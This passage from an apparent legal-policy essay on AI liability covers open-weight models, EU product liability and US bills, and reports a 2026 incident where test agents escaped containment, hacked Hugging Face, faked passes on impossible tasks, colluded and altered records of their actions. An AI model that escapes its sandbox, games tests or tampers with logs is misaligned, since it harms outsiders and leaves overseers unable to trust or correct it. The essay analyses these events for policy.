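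The patients' claim would still be difficult, because a model that does what a criminal asks isn't obviously defective. Defectiveness under the directive depends on what safety the public is entitled to expect, and a court might decide that this includes safeguards a stranger can't remove in an afternoon. The developer could not then reduce its liability by blaming the attacker, since under the directive a third party's act doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes.

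The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Charging for the software makes the supply commercial. So does taking users' personal data in exchange, unless the supplier uses it only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Giving a product away can also be commercial, for example in a promotional campaign. The exemption therefore protects a hobbyist much better than a company that publishes weights to win customers for its paid service.

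Such a company might not qualify for the exemption anyway. The directive describes open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone can freely use, modify and pass on. Many developers publish their weights but keep the training data and much of the documentation private, and a court could decide that such releases aren't open enough.

| How people in the EU get the model | Who is liable for a defect |
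|---|---|
| A hobbyist posts it free | Nobody |
| A company posts it free to attract customers | Probably the company, though it may be abroad |
| A European cloud company sells access to a foreign model | Probably the cloud company, as importer |
| A software company builds it into a product | The software company |
| A private clinic turns it into a tool for its own use | Probably the clinic, as manufacturer |

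The importer rule is meant for goods from outside the EU. If a Chinese factory makes a faulty heater, the injured person can sue the company that brought it into Europe or the factory's official representative there. If there is neither, they can sue a company that handled storage and delivery. A shop that can't name any of these, or its own supplier, within a month becomes liable. This works well for heaters because somebody has to ship them, but there may be no importer when an attacker in Munich downloads model weights directly from China. The website that stores the file probably isn't liable either, since the rule for online platforms covers sites where consumers make purchases and where the platform appears to be the seller or to control the seller.

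Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. A business that sold a version of the Chinese model with its refusals removed could therefore be liable. Someone who anonymously posted such a version for free would probably be exempt, even if identified.

The definition of a substantial modification may discourage a developer's staff from writing down that people will remove its safeguards. Where no other safety law sets a threshold, a change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer's original risk assessment didn't foresee it. A developer whose assessment predicts the removal could therefore find it harder to shift liability to the people who do it.

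Weights that developers published before the directive's start date, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro's in November, seem to stay under the 1985 rules no matter how long people keep copying them. If nobody is liable, or those liable cannot pay, a member state may compensate victims from a special fund, preferably one not funded by taxpayers.

Legal scholars disagree about whether open-source developers deserve any exemption from liability. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi argues that an exemption relies on a discredited theory that charities can't be sued. Tort law doesn't ordinarily excuse people for causing harm because they were being generous. In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Hong Wu supports exempting non-commercial, fully open systems to help open-source AI grow, but accepts that openness may increase misuse. Choi has the better argument about models with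 dangerous abilities, because the hospital's loss is the same whether or not the developer made money. Wu's exemption does little damage if it covers only hobbyists, because they couldn't pay $50 million even if they were liable.

### Judgments against foreign developers

The American hospital could try suing the Chinese developer in an American court. The court would first have to decide whether it had jurisdiction over a company whose only relevant act was to put a file on the internet. If the hospital won and the developer had $2 million in an American bank account, the hospital could seize that money, but it would have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the other $48 million of the judgment.

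Weil (2024), who supports liability, accepts in *The limits of liability* that such judgments may be hard to enforce and suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's awards. A treaty between the United States and its allies seems feasible, but China would have little reason to sign one that mostly made its own companies pay.

Weil also warns that AI development might move to countries with weaker liability rules. This is less of a threat for companies that sell to Americans, because American courts can still reach their customers' payments and their American assets wherever the engineers work. A developer that gives its model away and earns money elsewhere can ignore an American judgment much more easily. Strict liability is therefore weakest against foreign open-weight developers, who produce the best open models.

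The US government has stronger tools than a private claimant, but most of them also fail to stop free downloads. According to Stout, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a White House adviser accused the company of building it partly by copying from Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale, and the Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. But putting Moonshot on the government's export blacklist would restrict what Americans could sell to the company without stopping them from downloading its models. The main sanctions law also exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

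Rules about transactions and services are more likely to survive in court. The government could stop its own agencies from buying products built on a particular Chinese model, or restrict American companies that offer the model as a service. Because these rules apply to deployers and hosts, they would keep many hospitals from using the model but would not stop an attacker from running it on their own computer.

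### When liability stops open release

Some advocates of open models argue that heavy liability is in effect a capability limit. A hosted developer that expects lawsuits can charge risky customers more, monitor them or close their accounts. An open-weight developer can't do any of this and can't withdraw the model, so it would go on paying for misuse indefinitely. If liability is strict and the awards are large enough, its only safe choice is to keep the weights private.

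The argument is largely right. A company that won't publish because it expects to lose $500 million behaves much like one that the law forbids to publish. But a ban applies to every developer in the country, while liability deters those with a lot to lose. A start-up with $3 million can't lose more than that, so it may publish anyway. Campaigners who say they want to regulate only harm, but also want strict liability for everything people do with open weights, should admit that they are asking for a limit on release.

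That doesn't settle whether the limit is a bad idea. Openness has benefits, and the US government's NTIA, which advises on telecommunications and technology, listed several in its report on open models: more people can take part in AI research, a few large companies have less control over the market, and users can run a model without sharing their data. A hospital could use an open model to study patient records without sending them outside the building. Ramakrishnan adds that much of the research into how models work internally requires access to the weights.

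The choice of liability rule can determine whether a developer publishes a model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing would bring the developer $20 million in new business, give everyone else $300 million in benefits and cause $100 million in harm. Society would gain $220 million overall. Under strict liability, the developer would pay $100 million to earn $20 million, so it wouldn't publish. Under negligence, a court that counted the benefits to others could find the release reasonable, and the developer would owe nothing. If the harm were $400 million, society would lose $80 million, and a well-informed court should find the release negligent.

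Weil would keep strict liability and have the government subsidise beneficial AI separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change a developer's reasons for holding back a particular ability, and that a subsidy for each useful ability would be very hard to run. He is probably right, but under a negligence rule a jury would have to estimate the same benefits and harms, and nobody knows either well for a model that could help thousands of criminals and millions of other people.

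Stout's main concern is that restrictions on open models would protect a small group of American companies from cheaper rivals. Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, has argued that open weights discourage investment in better models. Stout points to Linux in response. This free alternative to Windows became the basis for Android and much of the cloud industry, and companies made their money from what they built on top of it. He also doubts that $200-a-month subscriptions could protect billions of devices, and notes that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, released the security tools from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source.

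The free speech argument is less certain. American courts have accepted that source code can be protected speech, because programmers use it to communicate ideas. Nobody reads a model's billions of numerical weights for ideas, so a court might treat them more like a machine. A lawsuit over damage a model did would also be easier to defend against a free speech challenge than a ban on publishing the model. Still, developers could plausibly argue that liability heavy enough to stop publication should face the same constitutional test as a ban.

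The practical objection is stronger. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the hospital's attacker would lose little if American developers stopped publishing theirs. Researchers and hospitals could also switch to Chinese models, so they would lose less than advocates of openness suggest, though they would then depend on Chinese developers. Liability for release would prevent more harm if American open models regained the lead or if China adopted a similar rule.

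### What businesses owe whichever model they use

Rules for deployers don't depend on any of this. If a European software company builds a free Chinese model into a medical product, it is liable for defects in the model as well as in its own code. It can't avoid that liability through a contract with the patient. A private clinic that adapts a downloaded model to sort its own patients would probably count as a manufacturer too, because the directive includes people who develop a product for their own use. In Colorado, an employer will have to give rejected applicants the same explanation whichever model ranked them.

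A business that uses a hosted model from a large developer may be able to recover some of the damages from that developer, but one that uses altered weights from a stranger has nobody to share the cost with. Hyperdimensional asks whether it is fair to leave small businesses with little technical expertise to bear such risks, for example when a hidden instruction on a website causes an AI system to harm an outsider. It is often unfair, but the alternative may be to leave the loss with the outsider, who chose neither the model nor the business. The business can at least pick a different model or buy insurance.

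Making European companies pay for a model's defects may also put some pressure on foreign developers, because those companies would have a reason to prefer developers that promise to reimburse them and keep assets in Europe. A Chinese developer that wants their business might make that promise, but it would have no such reason to compensate people harmed by users who download its weights for free.

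However, deployer rules do little about the attack on the hospital. Only the start-up's tool involved a business that a deployer rule could have made more careful. In the other three cases the attacker deployed the model himself, so a sector rule could bind only the hospital, for example by requiring it to keep offline backups of its records.

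## Misaligned systems and harms too large to compensate

Rules for deployers assume that a person or company decided to use AI for something. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing the agents on its own computers. No customers were using them, and OpenAI had never planned to release the main model behind them.

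The damage was small, but the attack is probably the best-documented case of a misaligned system harming an outsider, so it is a useful test of whether rules about use and harm would cover a worse case.

### What the agents did

OpenAI says it was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability, and it tried to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a software tool they shared. They found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they used these and further flaws to get into Hugging Face's internal systems. They took more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

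OpenAI let three outside investigators study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for a way to fake a pass. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

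Some agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained successful fakes, all of them small. This was a fairly modest form of misalignment, since the agents were trying to pass a test, not to hurt anyone. But neither OpenAI nor the test's designers intended this behavior.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier.

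| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI could see | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team noticed |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents using the shared tool to get further into the network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the tool | Staff took it offline and blocked the flaws they knew about; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
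| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | By the next day, staff had linked it to Hugging Face and stopped the test |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet know how significant the agents' messages were.

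### Harm before there is a customer

Most of the rules that campaigners want for uses of AI would not have applied to this attack. Identity checks apply to customers, and OpenAI was testing its own model. Sector rules cover regulated activities such as hiring or lending, not model testing. Compulsory insurance for deployers would not have covered the test unless the law counted a developer as a deployer of its own unreleased models.

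A product liability claim would probably fail too, because product liability applies to commercial sellers and OpenAI never sold the main model. At a Senate hearing in September, Senator Josh Hawley argued that AI developers should face the same product liability standards as other manufacturers, as Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. That standard would cover a faulty agent that a bank bought, but probably not one the developer kept for itself.

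Harm can begin even earlier, while a model is still in training. On 13 May, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs used someone else's exposed Hugging Face login to look for a file it needed. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, warn that rules focused on deployment therefore miss some of the most serious future risks. A licence required only before release has the same gap. Dario Amodei's proposed rules would avoid it because they start before training.

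Negligence and strict liability cover internal tests because they depend on the harm, not on a sale. Hugging Face could have argued that OpenAI was careless to restart the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the shared tool. OpenAI also reported that the monitoring it uses on its commercial products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, so a claimant could fairly ask why it monitored its own agents less closely than its customers' agents.

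### Who paid and who sued

Hugging Face bore the cost of containing the attack. Its investigators found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that commercial AI tools refused to help analyse the malicious code because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. A ban on publishing strong hacking models might have deprived it of that help.

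Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He asked OpenAI to release complete records of the agents' activity and provide $100 million worth of computing power for work on defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs wrote, and it seems no payment has been made public since.

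Delangue also ruled out a lawsuit. *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian report on his CNN interview, says that Hugging Face, with about 200 people, had neither the resources nor the wish to fight the largest AI developers in court. Strict liability would have made the case easier to win, but winning would not have been worth much more to Hugging Face. A hypothetical loss of $5 million would equal about 40 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at the rate reported in September.

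A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), has sued instead. On 29 September it filed what appears to be the first lawsuit over the attack. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Politico he thought it important that "somebody do it", according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

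LASST says that, as far as it knows, nobody's agent has hacked it. Its suit relies on California's unfair competition law, which requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to fight an unlawful practice, so LASST may have a chance. But the law doesn't let private claimants collect damages, so the suit can't put a price on the harm the way advocates of liability want.

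California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue without having suffered a loss. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab". This is partly true, since Anthropic found in July that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. But a court could find that several companies had been careless.

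### Hacking laws and intent

Prosecutors would have had a fairly simple case if a person had done what the agents did. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* says the conduct would probably fall under the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). But Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that the CFAA requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI meant to hack Hugging Face. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats it as an open question whether a company is liable under the Act when the intruder is an autonomous agent.

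In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI anyway. He compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment by the graduate student Robert Morris that disabled thousands of computers. A jury convicted Morris although he hadn't meant to do damage, and the appeal court upheld the conviction because he had intended his program to enter other people's computers without permission. OpenAI, however, had tried to keep its agents contained, though it did so badly. The comparison would be much closer if OpenAI had known that the agents were attacking outsiders and let them continue.

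Britain has a similar problem. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) notes that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act requires an "intent to secure access". Mishcon de Reya asks whether Parliament should create an offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause serious harm online.

Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves in civil cases by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST relies on this law. However, LASST also alleges that OpenAI accessed the systems "knowingly", and barring the defence doesn't prove that OpenAI knew. LASST may have to argue that the earlier warnings, or what the agents recorded, amount to knowledge on the company's part.

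### The AI Agent Accountability Act

In October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill that would deal with part of this problem. According to MeriTalk, the bill would bring operators under the CFAA if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. It would also make developers civilly and criminally liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack.

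OpenAI would count as both in the Hugging Face case. It knowingly ran the agents, so the dispute under the operator standard would be over whether it did so recklessly. MeriTalk's summary applies "reckless" to the agent, and that standard would be hard to use because criminal law has no settled way to judge a program's state of mind. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley's clearer description, which is liability for users who "deploy the agents in a reckless way". A prosecutor would point to the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. OpenAI would answer that it took the tool offline a week later and blocked every flaw it knew about before starting again.

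The developer standard fits the case better. OpenAI had reason to know that the agents could hack, because it was testing how well they did it. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. The company had isolated the agents, but it had given them a shared login and left out monitoring that it already used elsewhere. A jury could reasonably find that this wasn't enough. But prosecutors couldn't charge OpenAI with the new offences for what happened in July, because the Constitution forbids punishing people under criminal laws passed after the event.

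The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general ask a court to block operators and developers that commit or attempt these offences. They could do so even if the victim did not want to sue, as Hugging Face did not. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to an agent that deceived its developer about a safety test or sabotaged research without breaking into anything.

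As AI spreads, the operator standard would still apply to whoever runs a downloaded agent, but police could enforce it only if they could find that person. The developer standard is hard to apply to open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards. If a court decided that removable safeguards are never reasonable, the bill would in effect forbid publishing any agent that is good at hacking.

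Businesses that buy AI agents could face liability under both their contracts and criminal law. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A customer that ran an agent recklessly could be prosecuted under the bill and still have no claim against the developer. But a contract can't remove the developer's own criminal liability or stop a victim who never signed it from suing.

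### Was it a warning shot?

A warning shot is a smaller harm that reveals the danger of a much larger one while someone can still pay for the damage. The Hugging Face attack had this effect in politics, leading to a Senate hearing, a bill and a state lawsuit, and more than a thousand laboratory employees asked for help to prepare for a slowdown. OpenAI stopped all work with the internal model on 25 July. After it became public that OpenAI's agents had also targeted US government websites, the company announced a pause in training its latest models.

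The attack was much less effective as the kind of warning shot that Gabriel Weil's plan for punitive damages needs. The plan requires somebody to sue over the smaller harm, and Hugging Face, the only obvious claimant, declined. Large punitive damages might have changed its mind, though it would still have had to sue a company it hoped to work with.

A warning also has to reach somebody who will act on it. Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. In May, another attack forced the software registry RubyGems to suspend new sign-ups, and Dickinson Wright notes that independent researchers only later linked it to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI says it is investigating. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report that relies on NBC News, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control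 of agents in testing but published only 27.

The agents' attempts to alter their records are the most worrying part. They did this badly, and investigators got a detailed account of their actions from their messages. A more capable system might hide its traces well enough that no one would notice anything wrong until it caused a disaster.

### When the small incidents stop

Weil accepts that his plan wouldn't work for a danger unlikely to produce warning shots. Compulsory insurance has a related weakness, because insurers rely partly on smaller losses to learn which risks to charge for.

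A second worry is that liability could make the warning shots disappear. Suppose OpenAI can prevent another Hugging Face attack in two ways. It can spend $10 million blocking every route to the internet, or $200 million finding out why its training produces agents that cheat and fixing the cause. Either would end the lawsuits, so a company that cares only about lawsuits will choose the cheaper one. Its agents would still be just as willing to cheat, and they might be far more capable the next time they found a way out.

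Blocking agents' internet access is still worth doing, since it limits the harm they can do. The cheaper fix would be worse if it taught agents to cheat only when nobody was watching, because the company's record would then improve while the danger grew.

Weil acknowledges this danger and replies that a court should award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one. This doesn't solve the problem in the OpenAI example. If the cheapest way to prevent the small harm does nothing about the large risk, Weil's test allows no punitive damages, and the company has no financial reason to pay for the $200 million fix. Weil isn't sure that any politically viable policy would do much about risks that produce no warning shots.

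A court would also need to know what had caused the agents to misbehave. METR has called for independent investigations that could determine this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would work. A court could tell from their report whether a company had chosen the superficial fix. Otherwise, it would probably have to rely on the company's own account.

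### When nobody can sue

Only rules that change what developers do beforehand can help with the risk of human extinction. Strict liability and criminal penalties can't, because no court would be left to enforce them. Even a well-calculated insurance premium would leave the risk out, because an insurer that wants to make money has no reason to charge for an event after which it can't receive a claim.

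A lawsuit can also come too late in less extreme cases. The best-known American suit over a chatbot took 15 months to settle, without a trial. If the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows about thirteenfold in that time. The court would be judging a system that its developer had already replaced with a much more capable one.

Tort law does nothing when an AI system harms only its developer. The agents in OpenAI's tests also attacked the company's own systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator control over part of its cloud computing. This was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face and harmed no outsider, so nobody could sue. Yet a system that takes control of its developer's computers may be a more serious sign of danger than one that copies some code from a website. An insurer that covered the developer's own losses would have some reason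 to care about such incidents.

### Safety research and long causal chains

Liability also gives developers too little reason to pay for research that would make everyone's systems safer. Weil calls such research a public good, because one company can use its results without leaving less for the others, and because the results are hard to keep secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method for detecting cheating agents costs $100 million to develop and would save each of five companies $40 million in expected damages. Together they would save $200 million, but no single company would spend $100 million to save $40 million. Strict liability doesn't solve this unless the damages are much larger.

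Weil suggests prizes and public subsidies. Delangue tried to get something similar from OpenAI by requesting computing power and complete records. METR's investigation is another example, since its only payment from OpenAI was about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, yet any developer can learn from the result.

Some harms have too many steps between the developer and the victim for liability to address them. Weil's examples include misinformation and election interference, which are unlikely to support a lawsuit. In another example, a leading laboratory publishes details of how it trained a model, which helps slower competitors catch up, and the leaders respond by taking less care. If one of them later causes a disaster, no court would hold the first laboratory responsible, and Weil doesn't think it should. Sector rules can deal with some of the damage, such as undisclosed AI in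 election advertising. They can't slow a race between developers, but a coordinated limit on development could.

The Hugging Face attack also involved several parties, including the users who exposed their logins and the makers of the flawed software. The chain of causation was still short enough for a court to follow, because one company had built the agents, run them and kept the records.

### Governments that use AI

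Governments can often refuse to be sued. The United States has partly given up this protection through a statute that lets people sue over the carelessness of federal employees. The statute excludes punitive damages, and in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about damage from a military plane's sonic boom, the Supreme Court held that it doesn't allow strict liability claims. If Congress declared advanced AI abnormally dangerous and changed nothing else, Weil's plan would still not apply to a federal agency that trained or used such a system.

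Giving up the government's remaining protection from liability might not help much, because taxpayers would pay the damages and, as Weil notes, officials respond more to politics than to money. The gap in liability would become much larger if a government took over the leading laboratories. Insurance wouldn't help either, since a government that isn't liable has nothing to insure. A use-based rule is more promising than liability if somebody outside the agency can enforce it, because a legislature can still tell its own agencies what they may do with AI. Weil also mentions "law-following AI", meaning systems designed to obey the law even when an official orders them not to, but a misaligned system might not follow the instruction to obey the law.

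### Duties that apply before harm

Several proposals would require developers to act before there is any harm to compensate. An incident-reporting rule would require companies to tell a regulator when an agent escapes a test or evades monitoring. At the Senate hearing, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information about such incidents. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that without a reporting requirement, executives who discover a dangerous ability might hesitate to tell the government, especially after seeing it suddenly ban other companies' models.

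Existing duties to report data breaches fall mainly on the organisation that lost the data, which in the July attack was Hugging Face. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The attack would have had to qualify under another part of the law, such as the provision on models that deceive their developers. A better definition would include near misses, because people can still learn from them. It would also have to exclude trivial incidents, or regulators would receive as many useless reports as bank supervisors do.

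Outside audits can check what a company says about itself. The METR and Redwood investigation shows that they can be useful but depend heavily on the company's goodwill. OpenAI chose the period to study, excluded its own response and planned fixes from the investigation, and had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators say no important redaction went unexplained. They also admit that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their decisions about the text.

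A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, wanted a law requiring companies to accept outside investigators after any sufficiently serious incident. The commenter's model was the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. Claimants can't use the board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so an airline has less reason to fear an honest investigation. A similar rule for AI would partly answer Ketan Ramakrishnan's objection that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers. But claimants and courts would then have to establish the cause of the misbehaviour without the best report on it.

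In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) considers offering developers immunity from lawsuits if they accept audits and disclose more about their practices. This exchange is risky for misalignment because an audit can easily miss a problem that nobody yet knows how to test for, and the company would then not be liable for the harm that problem causes. Protecting only the investigation from use in court would give up much less liability.

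An embedded evaluator would work inside the company continuously, with access to its internal models. They might have seen the alert of 27 June and objected when the tests resumed on 7 July. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and even to review about 1,300 transcripts, the METR and Redwood team had to rely heavily on AI tools that it describes as often unreliable. An evaluator would have the same difficulty, and would also need to stay independent of colleagues they saw every day.

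How far these duties limit who may build AI depends mainly on whether an outsider can stop the work.

| Duty | What it could have done about the July attack | Is it a limit on building? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Told a regulator about the earlier escapes | No |
| Investigation after an incident | Found the cause before the tests resumed, if the earlier escapes had triggered it | Only if work must stop until it ends |
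| Embedded evaluator who advises | Warned OpenAI's leaders or a regulator | No |
| Embedded evaluator who can halt a test | Kept the tests from resuming | Yes, for that work |
| Approval before internal use | Required better isolation from the start | Yes, it is a licence |

An advocate of use-based rules could support incident reporting and advisory evaluators without accepting a licence. Both would help most with the first gap, harm inside the developer, because neither depends on a customer or an injured claimant. They are weaker against a company that hears the warning and carries on. Senator Richard Blumenthal made a similar complaint about the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge, saying that companies could stop feeling bound by it. If the danger is extinction, an evaluator who can only write a report does little to protect the public, so someone has to have the authority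 to refuse permission.

All these duties get harder to enforce as capabilities spread. The internal model behind most of the attack was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. It differed partly because OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents, so a rule that covers only the largest training runs could miss the next such model. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, by early 2027 a much smaller company could download one about as capable as Sol and try to train it the same way, with no evaluator present.

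## What legislatures and voters have accepted

People who prefer rules about use and harm often also argue that legislatures will pass and keep such rules, while the industry will defeat limits on who may build AI. The record up to early December 2026 supports this argument for narrow rules about use. It supports it much less for developer liability, which has also usually failed when the industry fought it.

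### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The state's Attorney General could have sued developers that did not comply. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it based strict standards on model size without properly considering whether anyone used the model in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

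That sounds like an endorsement of use-based rules, but in September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies to developers based on the size of their training runs. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* lists the law's main duties as publishing a safety framework, reporting certain critical incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

The bigger change was in the legal consequences for companies. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, called the first "more of a liability-focused bill" and the second, SB 53, "more focused on transparency" in an interview quoted by Schwarcz and Wolff. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Victims can still sue under ordinary law, so the cap limits only what the state can collect.

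Schwarcz and Wolff prefer incident reports to liability and think California was wise to make the change. They may be right about safety, but as a political precedent, SB 53 shows that a rule aimed at developers can pass once it places little burden on them.

### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's RAISE Act lost its strictest parts in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Industry groups opposed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Those changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since passed a frontier safety law, SB 315, which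 adds outside audits.

Even a transparency bill can fail. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. His bill cleared a committee without dissent. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the Trump administration wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. Fiefia later unseated a state senator with 69.5% of the primary vote, so Republican voters evidently didn't reject him for opposing the White House on AI.

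Texas, which Republicans also controlled, passed a law that mostly regulates how AI is used. It mainly requires government agencies and health care providers to disclose when they use AI to deal with the public, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The contrast fits the claim that use-based rules do better among Republicans, but two states are too few to prove it.

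Industry opposition doesn't always stop AI laws. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Europe's abandoned liability directive

Europe's experience counts against the view that liability is the easier demand. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that was much milder than strict liability. A claimant would have had to show that a company was at fault, for example because it had broken a safety duty. If they did, a court could have presumed that the fault caused what the AI system did. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

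Consumer groups supported the directive, but industry associations argued that the new product liability rules made it unnecessary. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, but the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses. The developer duties mainly require documentation, testing and risk management, and they don't stop anyone from building a model.

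The EU accepted another form of liability when it extended its Product Liability Directive to software. Campaigners may find it easier to extend a familiar law to AI than to pass a separate one.

### Audits in return for immunity

Some people have tried to make regulation acceptable to developers by offering them protection from lawsuits. Developers who let an approved private body audit them would be much harder to sue, which would make their costs more predictable. An early version of California's SB 813, which the nonprofit Fathom supported, offered certified developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage. Dean Ball, who distrusts the courts on AI, favours a similar exchange.

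How much the public gives up depends on the strength of the protection. To use invented numbers, suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in claims and an audit costs $3 million.

| Effect of passing the audit | Yearly claims the developer still pays | Gain after paying for the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | $0 | $47 million |
| Evidence that reduces payments by 10% | $45 million | $2 million |
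| No effect in court | $50 million | A loss of $3 million |

The developer would buy the audit in either of the first two cases. But with full immunity, it would no longer save anything by taking a precaution the auditors don't check, and the victims would bear the $50 million. With the weaker protection, it would keep most of its reason to be careful.

SB 813, as Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, resembles the weaker version. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that the company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The article describes the meaning as unclear. An audit would presumably help a defendant show reasonable care, so it should matter more in a negligence case than under strict liability.

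The law doesn't require any company to get an audit. A companion law, AB 1405, makes auditors register with the state and bars them from judging their own earlier work. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it didn't want a separate California system while national and international standards were still developing.

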